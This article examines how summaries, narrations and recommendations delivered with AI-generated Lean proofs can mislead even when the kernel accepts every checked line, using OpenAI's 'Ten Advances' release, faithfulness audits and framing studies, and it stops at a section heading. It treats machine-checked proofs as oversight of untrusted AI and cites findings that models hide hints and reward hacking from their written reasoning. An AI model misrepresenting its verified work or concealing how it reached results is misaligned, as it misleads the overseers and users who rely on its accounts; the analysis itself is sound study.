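# Persuasive framing and selective explanation around formally verified AI outputs

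## What a proof checker examines and what arrives beside the result

Formal verification means proving, in steps small enough for a computer to check, that a mathematical claim is true or that a program does what its specification requires. Specialists used to write nearly all such proofs by hand. AI systems now write them too, and they deliver the proof with a title, a summary, an explanation and often a recommendation. The computer checks the proof but not this accompanying prose, so a reader can form a false belief even when every checked line is correct. The prose may overstate the theorem, describe it in a way that pushes the reader toward one decision, or leave out other results that bear on that decision. Readers may also assume that the prose was verified because it appears beside a verified proof.

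The formal statement is the exact claim that the proof establishes, written in the checker's language. The checked core is the formal statement or a program, together with its accepted proof. Everything else delivered with the core is accompanying text. The generator is the AI system that produces the core and the text, together with its developer if people contributed to the work.

### How a proof assistant works

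A proof assistant is software in which people or AI systems write statements and proofs as code. Lean is the one that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and several start-ups use for AI mathematics.

To prove a theorem in Lean, an author first states it formally. For example, "every prime greater than 2 is odd" becomes `∀ p : ℕ, p.Prime → 2 < p → Odd p`. Instead of writing out the proof in full, the author usually uses tactics, which are commands such as "simplify" or "split into cases". Each tactic generates part of a proof term, the long, low-level form of the proof. Lean passes the finished term to its kernel, a small program that, according to Lean's documentation, "does nothing other than check proof terms".

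In Lean's logic, a statement is a type, and a proof of the statement is an object of that type. Checking a proof is therefore a computation. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernels, explains that the kernel works out the type of the proof term and compares it with the declared statement. The kernel accepts the proof if the two agree once the definitions are unfolded, and rejects it otherwise.

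Axioms are the statements that Lean takes as given. Ordinary mathematics in Lean uses three. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another lets a proof pick an element from any collection known to have one, and the last concerns treating related objects as equal. Authors can add their own axioms, and the kernel cannot check whether a new one is true. Lean's *Axioms* chapter demonstrates this by adding one false axiom, after which Lean accepts a proof that 2 = 5.

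A much more common gap is `sorry`, which an author types where a proof is still missing. Lean issues a warning and continues as if the gap were filled. `sorry` uses an axiom from which anything follows, so a theorem that depends on it has no proof yet. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on, and a careful reader checks that it lists nothing beyond the three standard axioms. The check marks in Lean's editor are weaker evidence, because they appear beside a theorem even when a lemma it relies on contains a `sorry`.

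Checking a proof does not require knowing who wrote it. However complicated the search for a proof was, it ends in an object that a small, separate program can check, a property logicians call the de Bruijn criterion. A bug in a tactic or a language model therefore cannot make a false theorem pass. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, from a university course, says the model and its search software "may be arbitrarily buggy without endangering soundness". At least in principle, bad intentions do not endanger soundness either.

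The section on validating proofs in Lean's reference manual puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as code written to trick the user, and it lists "unaligned AI" as a high-risk case. For such cases it recommends a tool called comparator. The person who wants the result writes a challenge file, which contains the statement with a `sorry` where the proof should go, and the untrusted party sends back a solution file. Comparator builds the solution in an isolated environment and checks that the statements and all their definitions match the challenge exactly and that the proof uses only permitted axioms. In its strictest mode, it also runs several independently written kernels.

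This protection has failed at least once. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about whole numbers. The disproof passed only because it exploited a flaw in the kernel. According to postmortem excerpts that the forum user skybrian posted in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers pushed a fix one hour after they received a report. The flaw could also defeat comparator, according to the release notes of Lean (2026). The text that accompanies a result can mislead readers even when the checker works correctly.

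The manual also separates whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean checks only the proof. The lecture illustrates the difference with a theorem named `primes_are_odd`, whose hypotheses are that p is prime and that p equals 4. No number meets both conditions, so the conclusion that p is odd follows trivially and the kernel accepts the proof. The theorem has a misleading name and lacks faithfulness, because its formal statement does not mean the same as the words that describe it.

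### Checkable work from systems nobody trusts

AI safety researchers have a use for a check that works regardless of the author. If a system's arguments are too long or too difficult for people to follow, and nobody is sure that the system is honest, people could accept only work that comes with a machine-checkable proof. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, presents Lean as a practical form of scalable oversight, the effort to supervise AI systems that produce more than people can read. Lean's kernel would check the proof, and a person would only need to check that the Lean statement matches the theorem people care about. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means comparing a short statement instead of reading a proof that runs to hundreds of pages. *Artificial Intelligence*, an essay on software and markets, extends the idea to actions. An AI agent that trades or lends would have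 to prove that a transaction follows the rules before executing it.

Formal verification is attractive because informal proofs can be hard to check. In February 2026, OpenAI posted a model's attempts at ten research problems from a challenge called First Proof. *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that correctness in such work "is hard to establish without expert review". At least one attempt that had at first looked likely to be correct lost that standing after experts criticized it, a dispute that a Lean proof of the same claim would have avoided.

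But the proposal covers only what the kernel checks. Miranda says the human still has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, and he calls a wrong statement with a valid proof "worse than no proof at all". Someone who cannot read Lean has to rely on a summary to learn what was proved, and the untrusted system may well have written that summary too.

### The contents of one release

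OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, released on August 1, 2026, announced results on ten problems, including high-dimensional sphere packing and the hardness of a lattice problem related to post-quantum cryptography. According to the company, an internal version of its Astra model found the arguments, humans used the same model to turn them into manuscripts, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean. The manuscripts and the Lean proofs are therefore separate texts, and the kernel checked only the Lean proofs.

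The Lean part of the delivery is thorough. *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity* (Kallel and El Louadi, 2026), an analysis of how easy proof checking affects mathematical knowledge, reports that the repository holds ten proof modules and twelve short files that give the headline statements on their own. The proofs contain no `sorry`, use only the three standard axioms, and come with settings for comparator and a second kernel. The statement files contain `sorry` on purpose because they are challenge files.

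| Item in the release | What it contains | Did the kernel examine it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lean proofs | Ten modules, one for each advertised result | Yes |
| Formal statements | The theorems and the definitions they use | In part: that they are well formed and that the proofs establish them, not what they mean |
| Manuscript | 249 pages of theorems and arguments for human readers | No |
| Narration | For each solution, the model's account of its thinking | No |
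| Repository records | Prior work, running times, and a review status of "agent-reviewed" | No |
| One-line descriptions | What each result is and why it matters | No |
| History | No progress on the main results "for at least a decade" | No |
| Cost | About $2,000 worth of tokens to find the solutions, with no count of failed attempts | No |
| Authorship | The model produced the arguments; people helped prepare the text | No |

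Some of the unchecked items are easier than others to verify without a proof checker. A specialist can read the manuscript for errors and compare the claims about history with the literature, and reviewers of the circuit-complexity result did question how the manuscript describes its originality. The narration is harder to check. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes a widely read blog, pointed out that the model reconstructed the story of each proof from reasoning traces that OpenAI did not publish. Outsiders can judge whether the story is plausible, but they can't compare it with the traces.

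Press coverage can blur the line between what Lean checked and the text that accompanies it. Quartz (2026) reported that the `sorry` count of zero meant that every step in the ten formalized proofs was "fully verified". That is correct, but a hurried reader could easily take it to cover all 249 pages. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) write in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* that the record does not support the claim that Lean has verified everything in the book. When OpenAI released the model to the public in September as GPT-6 Astra, Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) repeated the company's wording, that the model had resolved or made "substantial progress" on decades-old problems, but included none of the formally checked material.

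Still, readers would lose something useful if a developer left out the text. Klowden and Tao (2026), in *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, argue that mathematicians want an explanation of which parts of an argument matter most, which are new and which are routine. This explanation helps mathematicians see how a method might carry over to other problems, but formal logic does not capture it. The kernel therefore never examines the part of the output that people learn most from.

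### Two ways to divide the claims

Kallel and El Louadi distinguish three kinds of question a reader might ask. Derivational validity is whether the proof follows from the axioms. A machine checks this, and the effort required is falling toward zero. Representational fidelity is whether the formal statement and the definitions it rests on mean what the informal question means. An expert has to judge this, which takes roughly the same effort for each result. Epistemic significance covers novelty, importance and fair presentation, which a research community works out over time.

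Kallel and El Louadi also argue that no machine check can ever take over the task of judging fidelity, drawing on Fetzer's 1988 critique of program verification. Comparing a formal statement S with an informal question Q mechanically requires a formal version of Q, called S′. Whether S′ matches Q is then the original problem again. The chain ends only when somebody judges, without proof, that a formal text means what people mean. This reasoning seems correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs. It rules out a *proof* of fidelity but leaves open the possibility that a language model could make the final judgment, fallibly, as a human expert also would. Experiments are needed to determine whether models are good enough at it.

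Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish three claims. The formal claim is the proposition encoded in Lean, the published claim is the theorem the manuscript argues for, and the advertised claim is the broader achievement the announcement attributes to it. Linking the formal claim to the published one requires comparing what they mean. They caution against treating the step from the published claim to the advertised one as a logical implication, because it requires judging scope, prior work, novelty and credit.

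OpenAI's announcement reports a construction which proves that non-sofic groups exist, and adds in the same sentence that this addresses "a central open question in group theory". A reader who knows the definitions can compare the first claim with its counterpart in Lean. The second claim has no Lean counterpart, and nothing in the sentence indicates this difference.

The two schemes correspond fairly well, but Kallel and El Louadi compare the formal statement with the question the field cares about, while Sienicki and Sienicki compare it with the theorem in the manuscript. This difference matters because a manuscript could match its Lean code perfectly and still answer a slightly different question from the famous one. Neither scheme covers recommendations, presumably because a theorem about groups, unlike software, doesn't require anyone to decide whether to install it.

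### An invented example: the request scheduler

In a hypothetical case, a company asks an AI system for a request scheduler, a program that decides the order in which a server handles incoming requests. The system delivers the program with a Lean proof that the scheduler answers every request within 200 milliseconds whenever at most 1,000 requests are waiting. The formal statement is that for every request r, if N(r) ≤ 1,000, then T(r) ≤ 200 ms, where N(r) is the largest number of requests waiting at any time before r gets its answer and T(r) is how long the answer takes. Lean's kernel accepts the proof. In use, the queue exceeds 1,000 requests in 5% of hours. The summary delivered with the program recommends immediate adoption.

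Deliveries of this kind already exist. In the talk *Lean*, de Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, describes how a general-purpose AI rewrote the compression library zlib in Lean and then proved the new code correct for every possible input. Proofs about running software also depend on things outside the kernel, such as the compiler and the hardware. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* recounts how automated testing of a verified zlib found a memory error in Lean's own runtime, which the proof did not cover. No such problem arises in the scheduler example, where the theorem is faithful and the running program behaves exactly as the theorem requires.

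Even so, the theorem is an "if … then" statement, so it is true of any request for which the "if" part fails. A scheduler that took an hour to answer once 1,001 requests were waiting would satisfy it. The proof therefore does not cover response times when the queue is over the limit. The 5% figure is a fact about the company's traffic and is not in the formal statement. Before adopting the scheduler, the company would also need to know how much a late answer would harm it and how its present scheduler performs during the same busy hours. The recommendation depends on assumptions about all of these matters, which the kernel did not check.

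## How the written account can differ from what was checked

The text accompanying a checked proof can differ from what was checked in two ways. The theorem as written may differ in meaning from the formal statement, or the written proof may follow a different argument from the one the kernel accepted. A mismatch in the theorem is more serious, because it can lead a reader to believe something false. If only the proof differs, the theorem is still verified, but the written argument for it is not.

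Sometimes the written account plainly claims more than the formal statement. For example, a summary saying that the request scheduler gives every answer within 200 milliseconds would omit the condition about the queue. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers on the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which holds that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), a public build lists a proof of one counterexample as accepted by Lean, while the manuscripts claim that infinitely many exist. Anyone can see that difference by comparing the two, but a mismatch is much harder to spot when the words and the formula look alike.

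### When the formal statement means something else

*A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (Tao, 2026) describes an error in a project to formalize results about prime numbers. GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, translated an inequality the project needed into Lean, and AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, quickly proved the translated version. The inequality contained the expression n^(3/2), but Lean treated 3 and 2 as natural numbers. Division of natural numbers in Lean discards the remainder, so 3/2 equals 1 and the expression meant n^1. For n = 100, the intended value is 1,000 and Lean's value is 100. The code had passed Lean's type check and "looked" right, and Tao thought the fault was probably his own for not reviewing the translation carefully enough.

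Tao calls the episode a minor speed bump. Somebody would eventually have tried to use the lemma elsewhere in the project and found that it did not fit, provided that the final theorems had correct formal statements. That condition matters for AI releases because no later step in the project uses the headline theorem, so a mistake in its statement would not be exposed in this way before it reached the reader.

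*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI systems make such mistakes by having several of them translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. A translation passed if it compiled and two language models from different companies both graded its faithfulness at 9 or 10 out of 10. An agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search for definitions and read Lean's error messages, produced code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but only 57.7% also passed the faithfulness test. Human reviewers confirmed that real translation errors accounted for 23.8 percentage points of the 29.5-point gap.

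Newer models do much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5, but only 21% of its own single-attempt translations. A further review found the translator at fault in only 4 of the 54 newer-model translations that compiled but were rejected by GPT-5.2. Claude Opus 5.5 took part in that review, so it was partly judging its own work. Lean provided some independent evidence by proving nine pairs of differently graded translations equivalent. Textbook statements are also an easy test, because they mostly use notions that Lean's main library, mathlib, already defines.

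Translations of longer texts into Lean have been worse. In spring 2026, Meta announced that it had translated 26 mathematics textbooks into Lean, with 45,000 verified declarations. *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) quotes Lean users, including Jack McCarthy, who looked at a book for which Meta reported that 56% of the target statements were formalized. He could not find one formalized statement without a fatal error. Meta had checked the translations for faithfulness, but mostly with other AI systems.

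Even the benchmarks that developers use to compare AI provers have this problem. In *ProofGate*, Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu audited 438 proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2, all of which passed the strictest kernel-level check. On one of the two problem sets, an automatic comparison flagged 15.2% of the items because the formal statement did not seem to match the informal problem. The comparison is rough because it relies on a general measure of text similarity, but its result came within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts had found by hand. Yang and colleagues also opened the "released proofs" of another system, Goedel-Prover-V2, for the same benchmark and found only the problem statements, with `sorry` where each proof should have been.

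### Six kinds of mismatch

Kallel and El Louadi sort mismatches between a formal statement and the informal question into six kinds. They intend the list as a guide to what auditors should check, not as evidence that any particular proof is wrong.

| Kind of mismatch | What can go wrong | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quantifier scope | A constant may vary where the informal claim needs a fixed one | An error term in the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture |
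| Reformulated target | The author proves a more convenient statement and argues informally that it is equivalent | In the same project, density in a finite container instead of density as a limit |
| Local definitions | The author redefines a standard notion instead of using the library's version | 218 local definitions in *Ten Advances* |
| Restricted domain | The formal statement covers fewer objects than the words do | A condition on groups tested only on spaces from one of Lean's size levels |
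| Hypothesis met by construction | The proof shows that an object meets a formal condition, but the object may not be the intended one | The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture |
| Encoded computation | A claim about algorithms depends on the author's own model of a computer | The closest vector problem in *Ten Advances* |

The Kepler example shows how small a mismatch can be. The conjecture concerns the densest way to pack equal spheres, and its formal proof came from Flyspeck, a long and careful human project. Part of the proof bounds the density of a packing inside a ball of radius r by π/√18 + c/r. The intended claim was that a single constant c works for all packings, but the proof established only that each packing has some constant c, which may vary from one packing to another. The two claims differ only in the order of "for every packing" and "there is a c". The mismatch matters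 little here, because c/r shrinks to zero as r grows under either claim, so the limiting density is at most π/√18.

Kallel and El Louadi also measured how much an auditor of *Ten Advances* would have to read. The proof files total 20.6 megabytes and the statement-only files total 55.6 kilobytes, a ratio of 379 to 1. The statement about Connes's conjecture is 223 lines long, which they consider an afternoon's work for the right reader.

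The definitions are hard to check because the statement files introduce 218 local ones for 38 theorems, and a reader has to compare each with the usual meaning of the term. The result on non-sofic groups needs only 3, while the closest vector problem needs 40, including definitions of Turing machines and the complexity class NP. Kallel and El Louadi recommend using the library's definitions wherever they exist, which would leave less to audit. Their total of 218 does not separate definitions that duplicate the library's from definitions of notions it lacks, so it is unclear how much auditing OpenAI could have spared readers.

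Kallel and El Louadi conclude from the repository's "agent-reviewed" label that no human specialist checked whether the statements mean what they should, but they concede that the label only shows what somebody recorded. OpenAI says its staff helped formalize the proofs and takes responsibility for their correctness. Staff therefore worked with the code, but this does not establish that an expert in each field compared the definitions with standard ones.

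A second proof of the informal claim can make such an audit less urgent. The closest vector problem is to find the lattice point nearest a given target, and OpenAI's theorem shows that even approximating the answer within a factor of n^(1/400) is hard. Sienicki and Sienicki point to later work by Song, who proved hardness up to nearly n^(1/8). Hardness for the larger factor implies hardness for the smaller one if both papers define the problem the same way. A reader who accepts Song's proof doesn't need to trust OpenAI's 40 definitions to believe the published conclusion.

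### The dispute over Connes's rigidity conjecture

The best-known dispute about faithfulness in *Ten Advances* concerns a conjecture from the early 1980s by the mathematician Alain Connes. Mathematicians can build an algebra of operators, called the group von Neumann algebra, from any group. Different groups often produce the same algebra, but Connes conjectured that the algebra completely determines any countable group that meets two conditions. One condition is that the group has infinite conjugacy classes (ICC). Weisstein explains in *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture* that such a group is infinite, and so is the conjugacy class of every element except the identity. The other condition, Kazhdan's property (T), restricts how the group can act on Hilbert spaces.

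Disproving the conjecture requires groups that meet both conditions, differ from one another and still have the same algebra. OpenAI announced an infinite family of them. A day later, J. L. Nielsen published a critique. *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想！“AI证对了每句话，但已跟原猜想无关”* (梦晨, 2026) reported it as a human mathematician's refutation of the AI. Nielsen claimed to have traced the construction through 37,000 lines of Lean code and found that one of the groups was not ICC and did not have property (T). The critique was still circulating six weeks later, when the Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quoted its abstract. According to the abstract, Nielsen had also formalized the objections in Lean, "with zero errors and zero sorry", and the conjecture "remains open".

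Both sides had code that Lean had accepted. Unless the kernel has a bug, two accepted proofs cannot contradict each other, so the formal statements must concern different objects or use different definitions, and at least one side was describing its own code incorrectly.

梦晨 lists three ways the alleged failure could have arisen. Lean's definition of property (T) might differ from Kazhdan's, a proof about part of a group might have been accepted as a proof about the whole group, or the groups in the code might differ from those in the manuscript. Only the first could still invalidate the disproof. The kernel rules out the second. The third would make the manuscript misleading, but the conjecture would still be false, because any groups with the required properties disprove it.

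Kallel and El Louadi report that OpenAI's formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. They raise one question about its definition of property (T), which considers only Hilbert spaces in the same universe as the group. Universes are the size levels into which Lean sorts its objects. The restriction looks harmless for a countable group, because the vectors that matter span a separable space, and every separable Hilbert space has a copy at the lowest level. Kallel and El Louadi think an auditor could not settle the dispute from the statement alone, because the dispute is about whether the lemmas apply to the groups actually used. If the definitions are right, the kernel has already checked that the lemmas apply, so this view seems too pessimistic.

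Kallel and El Louadi report that by late August a mathematician at OpenAI had publicly rebutted the critique and commentators had found an apparent error in its group theory. The critique's text appeared to be machine-generated, and the institution it named seemed to exist only as a website.

*ICC property (T) groups without W\*-superrigidity* (Zhou, 2026) provided stronger evidence by disproving the conjecture with a different pair of groups. Both disproofs build a larger group from a group H and an abelian group D on which H acts. The larger group's von Neumann algebra depends on how H moves the points of a space called the dual of D, but it does not depend on the group structure of those points. Two different larger groups can therefore have the same algebra. OpenAI's construction uses the same H with two different choices of D. In one, every non-identity element of D has order two, while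 in the other some elements have order four. Since H has no non-identity elements of finite order, the larger groups cannot be isomorphic. Zhou uses the same H and D for both groups and changes only how H acts on D.

Zhou had a preliminary manuscript by July 27, before OpenAI's announcement. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol found most of the construction under Zhou's guidance, and Lean checked selected parts. The work is therefore independent of the *Ten Advances* project but not of OpenAI's models. It confirms that Connes's conjecture is false but, as Sienicki and Sienicki note, does not reproduce OpenAI's stronger claim of an infinite family. Weisstein says that family also answers whether only finitely many groups of this kind can share one algebra, but that answer still depends on OpenAI's proof.

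### When the written proof is not the checked proof

The written proof can be wrong even when the formal statement is faithful, because a theorem can have many proofs and the kernel checks only one of them. Bastounis and colleagues gave a chatbot running GPT-6 Astra a flawed proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is nonnegative whenever x ≥ −1, and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The claim is true, but the proof relied on the factorization (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. The model returned a Lean proof that used the correct factorization, (x − 1)²(x + 1), which can't be negative when x ≥ −1, and Lean accepted it. A reader who saw only the original argument and was told that Lean had accepted the "translation" would conclude that the wrong argument was right.

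Bastounis and colleagues attribute such cases to the procedure that many systems appear to follow. The system starts with a formal statement and a written proof. It drafts a Lean proof using the written one as a guide, then revises the draft until Lean accepts it. No step compares the accepted proof with the written one. If the written proof contains an error, the system can finish only with a Lean proof that departs from it.

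Zhang and colleagues found a related effect when models translate statements. Access to Lean's error messages accounted for most of their agent's improvement in producing code that compiled, but nearly half of that improvement consisted of translations that failed the test of meaning. Revising a statement is riskier than revising a proof of a given theorem, because it can change the theorem itself.

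Bastounis and colleagues' main case is OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. One lemma in the written proof solves an auxiliary equation on a two-dimensional torus and bounds the solution in terms of its input F. To control m derivatives of the solution, the written proof uses m + 4 derivatives of F, while the corresponding Lean theorem uses m + 5.

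The difference comes from how each proof sums a Fourier series. Solving the equation means dividing each Fourier coefficient of F by a number that can be small, which loses one power of the frequency k. Four extra derivatives of F then leave terms of about 1/(1 + |k|)³. In two dimensions the sum converges for any power above 2, so the paper's argument works with 3. The Lean proof uses the fourth power, which requires one more derivative. The paper's bound is stronger and, by this reasoning, probably correct, but Lean did not check it. The discrepancy does not affect the main theorem, because F is smooth and so has derivatives of every order.

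Their other example comes from a proof that two solutions must have the same velocity. The proof requires a bound on the pressure flux, an integral involving the differences between the solutions' velocities and pressures, cut off at a distance of about R. Let B measure the size of the velocity difference in that region and A the size of its gradient. The paper bounds the flux by a constant times (1/R)[(B + 1)B^(1/2) + R^(−3/4)B^(3/4)]. The bound proved in Lean is a constant times (B^(1/2) + 1)(A/R + 1/R²) + R^(−7/4)B^(3/4). Unlike the paper's bound, it depends on A, and it does not imply the paper's bound.

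The arguments differ as well. The paper relies on a published theorem about the Riesz transform, an operation used to recover pressure from velocity. The Lean proof uses a simpler fact about the same operation and compensates with an inequality that involves the gradient, which is how A enters. This is probably because the simpler fact is easier to prove in Lean, whereas the paper could cite the theorem. The formal version is stronger in one respect, since it holds at every time and the paper's version holds only at almost every time.

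Bastounis and colleagues state that they make no claim about whether OpenAI's written proof is correct, and neither example exposes an error in it. OpenAI's repository describes its contents as "Lean 4 formalizations of the results presented in" the papers. That description is fair if "results" means the main theorems, but misleading if a reader takes it to include every lemma.

The theorem holds, because Lean accepted a complete proof of it, but the written argument and its intermediate claims lack support. Mathematicians often reuse lemmas from other papers. Anyone who reused the four-derivative bound would be relying on the printed argument alone, so that argument needs the same refereeing as any other.

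If the Lean proof were translated back into English, somebody would have to check the new translation, as Bastounis and colleagues point out. The translation might also explain little. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, analyzed 96 projects from OpenAI's library of formal mathematics and found that 40% of the proofs were larger with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% in mathlib. Intermediate claims usually mark the important steps in a proof written for readers, but apparently not in many of OpenAI's formal proofs.

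### What undecidability implies for one paper

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no AI system can translate mathematics faithfully in every case. In their example, a textbook author picks a polynomial p from a long list, defines n as the smallest natural number for which p(n, x₁, …, xₖ) = 0 has no solution in natural numbers, and sets r = 1/(n + 1). The author then remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1. The algebra is trivial, but the remark makes sense only if such an n exists. With nine or more unknowns, no algorithm can decide whether n exists for every polynomial on the list. Even a device that solved the halting problem, by determining whether any given program ever stops, would not be enough.

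Lean doesn't require a translator to check that the number exists, because its command for the least element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 when the set is empty. For example, p = x₁ + x₂ − n has a solution for every n, with x₁ = n and x₂ = 0, so the number that the author defined does not exist. The Lean version silently sets n = 0 and r = 1, and the kernel accepts the identity. Similarly, Lean rounded the exponent in Tao's inequality to a value that nobody had intended.

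The example is a convincing warning about default values. The undecidability result matters less for any particular paper, because it only rules out a single procedure that is right about every possible text. A procedure could still be right about almost every text that mathematicians write, or could avoid this error by refusing to translate until it has a proof that each object exists. Whether a statement has a proof is also undecidable in general, yet AI systems find proofs of hard theorems. Human referees face the same limit unless human judgment can do what no algorithm can.

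Bastounis and colleagues read OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean code and found two discrepancies, which partly answers whether the paper matches the code. GPT-6 Astra found the same discrepancies in about three minutes each once they had told it where to look. Those two examples are their only evidence of a mismatch, since the theorem about hardness doesn't bear on whether two particular finite documents match.

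### A model's account of its own reasoning

The model's narrations in *Ten Advances* are claims about how it found its arguments. They can be unfaithful even if the written proofs match the Lean proofs line by line, because the model could have reached the same correct argument in many different ways.

Yuen (2026) discusses one of these narrations in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*. He had proved a weaker version of the theorem ten years earlier, but he found the narration "interesting but opaque". It states the problem, then leaps by intuition to the key idea and carries out some unusual calculations. He similarly complained that the manuscript spends many pages on routine setup and introduces the crucial step in Section 4 as though it were obvious. Yuen could imagine checking the calculations in an afternoon, but he still didn't know why anyone would have tried this approach.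 His reaction shows that the narration failed to explain the discovery to one well-prepared reader, but not whether the narration is true.

Experiments on simpler tasks give some reason for doubt. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In a separate experiment, they trained a model in six environments with a flaw that earned reward for wrong answers. The model exploited the flaw on more than 99% of prompts, but in five of the environments it mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

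These figures come from early-2025 models, and a planted hint is very different from months-old mathematical literature or a failed proof attempt, so they can't be used to estimate how much the 2026 narrations leave out. But the figures describe reasoning that models wrote while working on a question. OpenAI's narrations retell such reasoning afterward, so they can omit whatever the original omitted and more.

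### Errors by critics

People who check the written account also make mistakes. An early audit reported that a lemma in Chapter 6 of *Ten Advances*, on quantum parallel repetition, had a condition the wrong way round. The chapter concerns two players who play many copies of a game at once, and the condition involves the probability of losing a copy. The manuscript writes losing as the event of winning with a bar on top. Software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar, so the auditors were criticizing a formula about winning that the manuscript does not contain. Sienicki and Sienicki, who had contributed to that audit, withdrew the objection after they looked at the typeset page, and no confirmed error in the chapter remains.

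In their wider survey of 18 assessments of the ten chapters, Sienicki and Sienicki report no confirmed substantive error in any principal result, but they acknowledge that they are not independent of the reviews they summarize. The assessments also vary in depth.

Chapter 8, on Ehrhart's volume conjecture, drew the most serious reservations. One reviewer asked for minor revisions and another for major ones. The second found no counterexample or false step, but considered several analytic passages too compressed to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki rate the chapter "verification incomplete". A later paper by Liu determines when the theorem's bound holds with equality, but it does not fill in the missing steps. Lean's acceptance of the theorem does not fill them in either, because the formal proof may have avoided them by taking a different route.

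## Framing: one checked result described in different ways

Writers can describe the same checked result accurately in several ways and give readers different impressions. Researchers call this framing and distinguish two forms. In equivalence framing, logically equivalent descriptions of one fact lead readers to different choices. A surgeon can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die, and patients may react differently even though the information is the same. In emphasis framing, a writer stresses some true features of a result over others. One leaflet about the operation might open with the short hospital stay and another with the long rehabilitation.

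A proof checker cannot detect either form. Lean's kernel takes a formal statement and a proof as input, so rewording the summary does not change its result. Even a tool that could decide without error whether an English sentence is true, given the formal statement and the known facts, would not be enough. It would give the same result for two equivalent sentences, because they are true in exactly the same circumstances. It would also pass two sentences that differ in emphasis if both are true. Choosing between them requires knowing who will read the sentence and what they will decide, which the formal statement does not include.

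### The disease problem

Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the best-known demonstration of equivalence framing in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programs. One group read the programs' outcomes described as lives saved, and the other read them described as deaths.

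| Wording | Certain option | Gamble | Share choosing the certain option |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved (152 students) | 200 people will be saved | A 1/3 chance that all 600 are saved and a 2/3 chance that nobody is | 72% |
| Deaths (155 students) | 400 people will die | A 1/3 chance that nobody dies and a 2/3 chance that all 600 do | 22% |

If 200 of 600 people survive, 400 die, so the two certain options are the same program. The two gambles are also the same. Yet changing the wording shifted the share of respondents who chose the certain option by 50 percentage points.

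Later studies confirm the effect but find it to be smaller. Klein and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, repeated the problem with more than 6,000 participants in 36 samples and found a standardized effect of 0.60, compared with 1.13 in the original. Steiger and Kühberger (2018) reanalyzed an older collection of experiments on risky choices, corrected for journals' preference for positive results, and found an effect of 0.52.

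Researchers still argue about whether the two wordings are equivalent. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, found that many participants read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200". On that reading, the certain option is better when the wording is about lives saved, so preferring it there is reasonable. The framing effect disappeared in Mandel's experiments when the text said "exactly 200", although Chick, Reyna and Corbin (2016) removed the ambiguity in other ways and still found an effect. The ambiguity matters for verified results because many of them are bounds. A theorem that guarantees a response within 200 milliseconds means "at most 200", and if a summary drops the "at most", readers can't tell that the figure is an upper bound.

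### Two descriptions of the scheduler

The request scheduler from the first section is proven to answer within 200 milliseconds as long as no more than 1,000 requests are waiting. The queue exceeds that limit in 5% of hours, or 8.4 hours a week. The summary could describe the same theorem and traffic figure by saying that fast responses are "guaranteed in 95% of hours" or that there is "no guarantee for about eight hours a week".

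The disease problem is an imperfect guide to how a buyer would react, because people in it choose between a certainty and a gamble. In a closer experiment, Levin and Gaeth (1988) found that people rated ground beef more favorably when it was labeled 75% lean than when it was labeled 25% fat, but the difference shrank once they had tasted the meat. By analogy, the 95% wording should make the scheduler look better, mostly to buyers who haven't yet tried it. This is a guess about a new setting, and engineers who read service guarantees for a living might convert one figure into the other without thinking.

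Both descriptions can also mislead readers. They may take "no guarantee" to mean "slow", yet the scheduler might respond quickly in most of those eight hours. They may take "95% of hours" to mean "95% of requests", which is probably too generous, since long queues tend to form when traffic is heavy. If a busy hour brings four times as many requests as an ordinary one, the busy hours account for 0.05 × 4 = 0.20 units of traffic and the others for 0.95, so about 17% of requests arrive in hours when the queue passes the limit. Counting hours instead of requests is a choice of emphasis that the proof does not address.

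### Slanted abstracts and clinicians

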